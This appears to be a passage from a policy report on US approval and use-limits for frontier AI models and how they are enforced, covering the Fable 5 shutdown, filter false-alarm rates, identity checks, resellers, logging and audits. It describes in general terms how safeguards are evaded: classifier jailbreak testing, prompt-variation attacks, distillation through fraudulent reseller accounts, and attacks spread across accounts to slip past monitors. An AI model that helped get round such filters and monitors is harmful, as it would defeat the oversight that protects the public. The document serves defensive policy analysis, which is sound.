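The administration reportedly finished the framework required by the June order in early August but didn't publish it, and it was still secret in October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The order had outlined early access and a joint choice of partners, but outsiders couldn't check whether the final framework went further. The test for which models are covered is also classified, so a developer may have to ask officials whether its model qualifies.

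By 13 October the White House and some leading AI companies had published the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes it as a voluntary path towards a standard for self-regulation. He calls it a step forward in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. Because the commitment is voluntary, it places no legal limit on users, uses or release dates, and it doesn't replace the unpublished framework.

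### The dispute over de facto licensing

Conner also argues, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the president now sets the standards for powerful models, chooses their first users and decides when the public gets them, with no explicit authority from Congress. Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. In Conner's hypothetical examples, officials give one political party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other's, or delay a model that competes with one from a company in which the president's family has invested.

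Critics with quite different politics share some of his concerns. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market R Street Institute, asks whether the government can shut down an American AI laboratory every time someone finds a flaw, since all software has flaws. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written for Transformer by a supporter of AI oversight, objects that the administration chose the "least answerable instrument" available.

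Kessler's testimony makes the White House's denial harder to accept. Companies can legally decline to join, but he told the House committee they now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order. It's less certain that every major release now needs permission, because the evidence for that comes mostly from anonymous officials and a few weeks in summer.

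There is a good case for giving the government some power of this kind. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and it refused. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, a purely voluntary scheme would have left the model on sale. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the most advanced models, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports. Conner accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, if the government discloses its use and courts can review it.

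But the public evidence doesn't show that Fable 5 was an emergency. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Kessler said the government had made its own assessment and referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center later rated even the original safeguards highly. The government may have had other evidence, but it hasn't published any. The shutdown also harmed security. In a letter quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, security leaders wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders".

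Others oppose any prior approval, however open the process. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argued in May that developers work in cycles of months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He also warned that technical decisions would become political once companies needed permission, and that criminals could still use foreign models. He wanted the government to test models with developers but have no power to delay their release.

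Castro's political warning looks stronger after June, when the administration restricted a company it was already fighting in court over military uses of Claude. His point about foreign models is also strong, because the US can't recall model weights that people have downloaded from a Chinese developer. But the comparison with aircraft exaggerates the likely delay. GPT-5.6 reached the public in less than two weeks, and the order's full review period is only 30 days.

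*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes a mandatory 30-day review by an independent agency, running largely alongside developers' existing tests. The agency would publish unclassified findings, and emergency restrictions would lapse if it missed its deadlines. Companies can plan for such a review. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 18 days, five days longer than OpenAI's preview, and probably did much more damage than the preview because customers had already built products on the model.

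## What enforcement a use-limited approval needs

Corn, fuel, drugs and AI models restricted to certain uses have ended up in other uses in different ways, but regulators have seldom been the first to notice. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Limit | Marker | Who could see the use | Who found the leak, and when | Who paid | Could anyone withdraw the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
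| StarLink corn | No human food | A protein, but regulators had no test | The farmer, until the first sale | Campaigners, 28 months after approval | Mostly Aventis | Seed within weeks; grain took years |
| ProdiGene's vaccine corn | Field trials only | Visible among soybeans | Government inspectors | Inspectors, the next season | ProdiGene | Yes, by destroying the soybeans |
| US untaxed diesel | No road use | Red dye | Roadside inspectors | Inspectors, on the spot | The truck's owner or driver | Not needed, since a leak costs only tax |
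| British and Irish marked diesel | No road use | Dye and hidden markers, which gangs removed | The launderer | Tax officers, after an unknown delay | Taxpayers | Only the fuel that officers seized |
| Off-label drugs | No promotion of unapproved uses | None | The doctor | Researchers, often years later | Patients; Pfizer in one large case | Yes, but approved patients would lose it too |
| Isotretinoin | No use in pregnancy | A pregnancy test | Doctor, pharmacist and database | Patients and doctors, typically within weeks | Patients | Yes, one patient at a time |
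| Llama | No military use | None | The user | Journalists, five months after the users published | Nobody | No |
| Claude at the Pentagon | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | None | The Pentagon | No reported leak | Anthropic, in the dispute | Not by Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Listed organisations only | None | Anthropic | Journalists, after two weeks | Nobody, as far as is public | Yes, by closing accounts |
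| Claude Fable 5 | No hacking and some other subjects | None | Anthropic | Amazon's researchers, within days | Customers, who lost access for 18 days | Yes, the same evening |

Inspectors found leaks themselves only when they knew where to look and could recognise what they saw. Limits also held better when enforced at a bottleneck, such as a fuel terminal or the isotretinoin database, than when they relied on thousands of farmers to comply. The costs often fell on people who had broken no rule, such as grain merchants who never bought StarLink.

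AI models are in some ways harder to control than these products, because they can be copied at no cost and the same request can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose. But control is easier when a company hosts the model, because it can log the model's use and switch it off.

### How many flags are true

Forbidden requests are also rare, and that alone makes a filter's flags unreliable. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) serve a forbidden use. Its filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 99 forbidden requests and 99,999 permitted ones, so only about 1 flag in 1,000 is correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take more than 8,000 hours.

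If a share *p* of requests is forbidden, and the filter catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of flags that are correct is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, halving *f* nearly doubles this share, while raising *r* barely changes it.

A test on balanced data hides this problem. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial message filter on 2,332 invented messages, about half of them harmful. Its detector for social engineering, in which a fraudster manipulates someone into giving up money or passwords, caught 92.5% of the harmful English messages and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the harmless ones. Nearly 96% of its flags were correct. At the same error rates, about 18% of flags would be correct if 1% of messages were harmful, and fewer than 1 in 4,000 flags would be correct if 1 in 100,000 messages were harmful.

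Anthropic's filters for weapons-related requests raise far fewer alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a version that runs a check needing little compute on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a check that needs more. In a background test on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. Even at that rate, if 1 exchange in 100,000 were forbidden, at most 1 flag in 50 could be correct. Despite flagging so little, the filter was hard to defeat. In 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's, although experts with automated tools did break an earlier two-stage version.

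Vetting users can also cut false alarms. Suppose security professionals cause 90% of false alarms because they regularly ask about hacking, and the company moves these users to a separate service. The table compares how this move and a more accurate filter would each affect the flags on the public service.

| Filter and traffic | Flags per 10 million requests | True flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms | About 100,100 | 1 in 1,000 |
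| Same filter, after the professionals leave | About 10,100 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.05% false alarms | About 5,100 | 1 in 50 |
| 0.001% false alarms | About 200 | 1 in 2 |

Forbidden requests should be even rarer among vetted professionals than among the public, so a flag on a professional's request is more likely to be a false alarm. It makes sense to loosen the filters for these users and rely on knowing who they are.

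Reviewing whole accounts can help more. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and two of those accounts send all the forbidden requests, 50 each. An honest account gets one false flag on average, while each misuser gets about 50 flags. If the company investigates every account with at least ten flags, it will find both misusers, and the chance that any honest account reaches ten is less than 1%.

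That calculation assumes that false flags occur at random, which they don't. A virologist doing legitimate work might get ten in a morning. The calculation also fails if a misuser sends one forbidden request from each of 100 accounts, so the company has to link accounts that belong together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested software that does this. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the software caught 81% to 87% of attack campaigns and refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% and refused 2.7%. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests. The new monitor did much worse with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and real traffic may contain many thousands.

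A grain test detects a physical marker that is present however the farmer planned to use the corn. An inspector who doubts a result can repeat the test, but rereading a prompt doesn't reveal how someone will use the answer.

The company's response to a flag therefore matters as much as the error rate. If 999 flags in 1,000 are wrong, it is still tolerable to send flagged requests to a weaker model, but not to close an account or accuse a customer without other evidence.

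### When cheating stops paying

Someone who weighs the odds will obey a limit if *qF* > *G*, where *q* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from cheating. The American limit on dyed diesel, which is sold untaxed for off-road use, meets this condition once inspectors catch about one illegal fill in 20.

A licensed business might earn $100,000 by letting clients use a model for a forbidden purpose. If getting caught would cost it $5 million in fines and lost contracts, cheating loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds 2%. The business also has an address and a bank account, so the regulator can collect the fines.

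An unlicensed reseller might earn the same $100,000 while risking only $5,000 in prepaid credit, so catching it every time wouldn't be enough to deter it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, including in countries where the makers don't offer it. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the study appeared. A larger official fine would make little difference to sellers who can't be found.

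Closing accounts is a weak penalty too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The laboratories bought access through resellers, who replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with other customers' requests.

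The total comes to roughly 670 exchanges per account. Closing accounts would deter the copiers only if a new one cost more than 670 exchanges were worth to them. Identity checks can raise that cost. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* reports that OpenAI requires developers to show physical identification before using its advanced models, and that each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. A network of 20,000 verified organisations would need 20,000 documents, although criminals can buy stolen ones.

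The deterrence condition covers only people who weigh the penalty against the gain. It won't stop someone planning mass murder, and it would not have deterred StarLink corn growers who had never heard of the food ban.

### Identity checks and duties on resellers

OpenAI and Anthropic already check identities before they loosen their hacking filters. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals need a government ID check and, since September 2026, a login key tied to a physical device. Anyone without the key goes back to ordinary access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a photo ID and sometimes a live selfie from individuals, and a business registration number from organisations. It caps the two higher tiers at 75 and 25 users per organisation. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds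 its cap, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number of users comes down.

*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an Anthropic approval email that a customer published, also limits access to the uses described in the application. Anthropic can narrow or revoke the access if the customer's activity falls outside those uses. This comes close to a use-limited approval, because Anthropic can compare the customer's traffic with a stated purpose. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better AI than attackers, suggests a tighter version in which access could end once the defender finishes a named task, such as fixing the flaws in one program.

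An identity check still can't show what an honest-looking customer intends. In *Papers at the Front Door*, Avis (2026) describes a hacker who attacked South Korean banks with a free Chinese tool and commercial models, including Claude. Investigators traced the hacker through files left open on the internet, and Avis argues that a register of AI users would have done no better. That is fair for this careless hacker, but a more careful one would have left investigators with little except account records.

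Resellers need their own duties, because one reseller's account can serve thousands of people. Anthropic's programme covers only a member's own security work by default. A firm that serves clients must get separate approval for each service, and its staff must run the model and review the results before the client sees them. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI bars members of Daybreak, its trusted-access programme, from extending that access to customers.

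Those rules are strict enough for hacking tools but would shut down much of the ordinary software trade. For less dangerous models, a regulator could require resellers to attach a stable customer number to each request. The model's maker could then review accounts without learning customers' names, and the reseller would have to identify the customer if an investigator asked.

### Logs, test purchases and detection methods

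Logs let someone compare a customer's behaviour with its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. A few approved reviewers can read the conversations an automated system flags.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many regulated firms found even this hard to accept, so the company planned to let customers keep the logs and review the flags themselves. The customers' staff may already have clearance to read confidential legal or financial material. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must then provide people to handle the alerts. An approval should also give an outside auditor access to the same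 flags, in case the customer itself breaks the rules.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what such auditors would need, including access to the models, incident reports, internal risk assessments and decision logs. It also mentions that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets during a test, though so far only on small systems outside commercial use. An inspector might use something similar to search customers' logs for one kind of misuse without reading everything else.

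Thirty days of records is probably too little for an audit. StarLink had been in food for about a year before anyone noticed, and the military use of Llama took months to become public. A regulator could let companies delete most conversations after 30 days but make them keep flags and account summaries for longer.

Regulators can also find leaks by buying access, as Zhang and colleagues did. They found their first unofficial services, or shadow APIs, in code that researchers had published with conference papers. Of 92 projects that called AI models over the internet, 21 used a shadow API. Zhang's team then tested 24 model offerings from three sellers by comparing their answers to carefully chosen questions with the official models' answers. Eleven failed this fingerprint test and three more differed substantially. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and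 about 37% through the resellers.

Some shadow sellers are therefore probably passing off other models as the ones they advertise, which is fraud but not leakage. To find the real leaks, a regulator could send a distinctive prompt through a seller and ask the model's maker which account delivered it. The maker could then trace that account to a payment, even if the seller is anonymous.

After StarLink, Taylor and Tick asked whether every developer should have to supply a practical test before approval. An AI developer could supply a detector for each forbidden use and its error rates. The regulator would need to check those rates on material the developer had never seen. The filter in Tuzhykov's study caught 94% of harmful messages written by Claude and 90% of those by Gemini, but only 68% of the 28 in a control sample from a third model. Because that sample is small, the true gap could be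 much smaller or larger. The filter also changed its decision on 3.2% of cases when Tuzhykov repeated the test, so the regulator would need to run the test more than once.

Watermarks can help identify AI output, but those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't show whether the person who made the request had permission. Avis reports that OpenAI is adding a watermark to ChatGPT text in the European Union, with a detector that only approved researchers and expert organisations may use. Google lets anyone who signs in check images, video and audio for its watermark.

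### Reporting, recall costs and withdrawal

A duty to report leaks is useful only if somebody must respond. Before the 2000 planting season, EPA had a survey showing that StarLink growers were selling their corn for food, and farmers planted more of it anyway. An approval could set deadlines for the seller to report a leak and for the regulator to decide what to do. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic promised to notify the government of significant bypasses and to set up a round-the-clock team to watch for reports. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit reports.

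Sellers will look less hard for bypasses of the use limits if reporting one could close their business. Minor bypasses should therefore lead to a repair deadline, and only serious ones to suspension. The seller shouldn't be the only party that decides which bypasses are serious.

Aventis was rich enough to pay for most of the StarLink clean-up, but a small AI reseller could close instead of paying. A regulator could demand a deposit, bond or insurance before the seller gets access. A 50% chance of losing a $200,000 deposit would cancel out the reseller's $100,000 gain. Anthropic asks members of its higher cyber tiers for background checks and evidence of their security work, but its application list includes no deposit or proof of insurance. Saparning would have insurers read a deployment's certificate before covering it. Insurers would also need a history of claims to set a sensible price,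 and AI has little so far.

The seller should also practice withdrawing access. Anthropic could turn Fable 5 off for everyone in an evening, but not for only the people the government's order covered. A drill would have exposed that before an emergency. The regulator could name one customer, use or reseller, then measure how long the seller takes to cut off access and how many other customers lose service. The drill should include the cloud platforms, because Anthropic gave a date for restoring Fable 5 on its own services but promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's only as quickly as it could.

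American regulators would probably need new powers to demand all this. Mark and Scher conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that Congress would have to pass a law before an agency could run an approval system for AI models. They expect such a system to survive a free-speech challenge, but warn that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for the technology. Companies can already impose most of these conditions by contract, but they then write the rules and judge the breaches, with a commercial interest in both.

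### Costs in privacy, access and power

Every identity check creates a record that somebody can steal. Kolas (2026) warns in *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* that collections of passports, driving licences and selfies attract hackers. Even a system that shows a website only a proof of age needs an earlier identity check. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, for identity checks, and that users have criticised how Persona handles stored data.

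The best way to limit this risk is to check fewer people. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping weaker systems broadly available and adding registration, identity checks and monitoring as capability rises. A student who wants help with an essay could then use a weaker system without uploading a passport, so the company would have no copy to lose.

Vetting rules are each sensible on their own, but together they also favour established firms over new ones. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest cyber tier in two days and for its middle tier in two weeks, but it says demand is delaying middle-tier decisions. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for a year, employ two certified testers and produce evidence of recent work.

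Whoever runs the checks gains power over everyone who needs approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, and it reviews applicants for the top tier with the US government. A rejected applicant may reapply after seven days, but the new application goes to the same company. An approval system should require written reasons for decisions and allow appeals to someone independent. It should also publish how many applicants each tier rejects and how long they wait. Outsiders could begin to spot favouritism from those figures, and attackers would learn nothing useful from them.

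### Enforceable limits by type of distribution

A company that hosts its own model can enforce limits on subjects and on users. It can block requests about pathogens, loosen the block for an identified laboratory and withdraw that laboratory's access within a day. Limits on purpose are weaker, because they can work against an organisation that has stated its purpose, keeps auditable records and has something to lose, but not against an anonymous person who sends one ambiguous request. A regulator should approve the hosting company's whole system of filters, checks and records, and test it regularly, since a new filter can immediately change which uses the approval allows in practice.

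Authorised resellers can meet nearly the same standard if they identify their customers, pass on customer numbers and share liability for leaks. Their limits hold best when they sell a finished product that does one job, such as writing up medical consultations, because it leaves much less room for misuse than an open prompt box. Unofficial resellers won't accept any of these duties, so the realistic aim is to make their accounts quick to find and expensive to replace.

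When a customer runs the model on its own systems, the maker usually can't see how it is used or stop a use that wasn't approved. Enforcement then depends on a contract, logs that the customer can't edit and an inspector whom both sides trust. The maker also keeps some influence if the customer wants the next version. These measures can work for a bank or a hospital, which regulators already inspect. They are much weaker for an army, because the government that would have to punish a breach may also have ordered it.

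For open-weight models, a limit on use binds only people who choose to obey it or who operate in public. Regulators can act against a company that sells a forbidden product built on the model, and hosting sites can remove copies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies verify customers and log their use of computing power, but these checks apply to the large amounts needed for training. People can run many finished models with far less computing power, including on their own machines. A regulator deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights should therefore treat the decision as approval for every use and every user, and assume the weights cannot be recalled.
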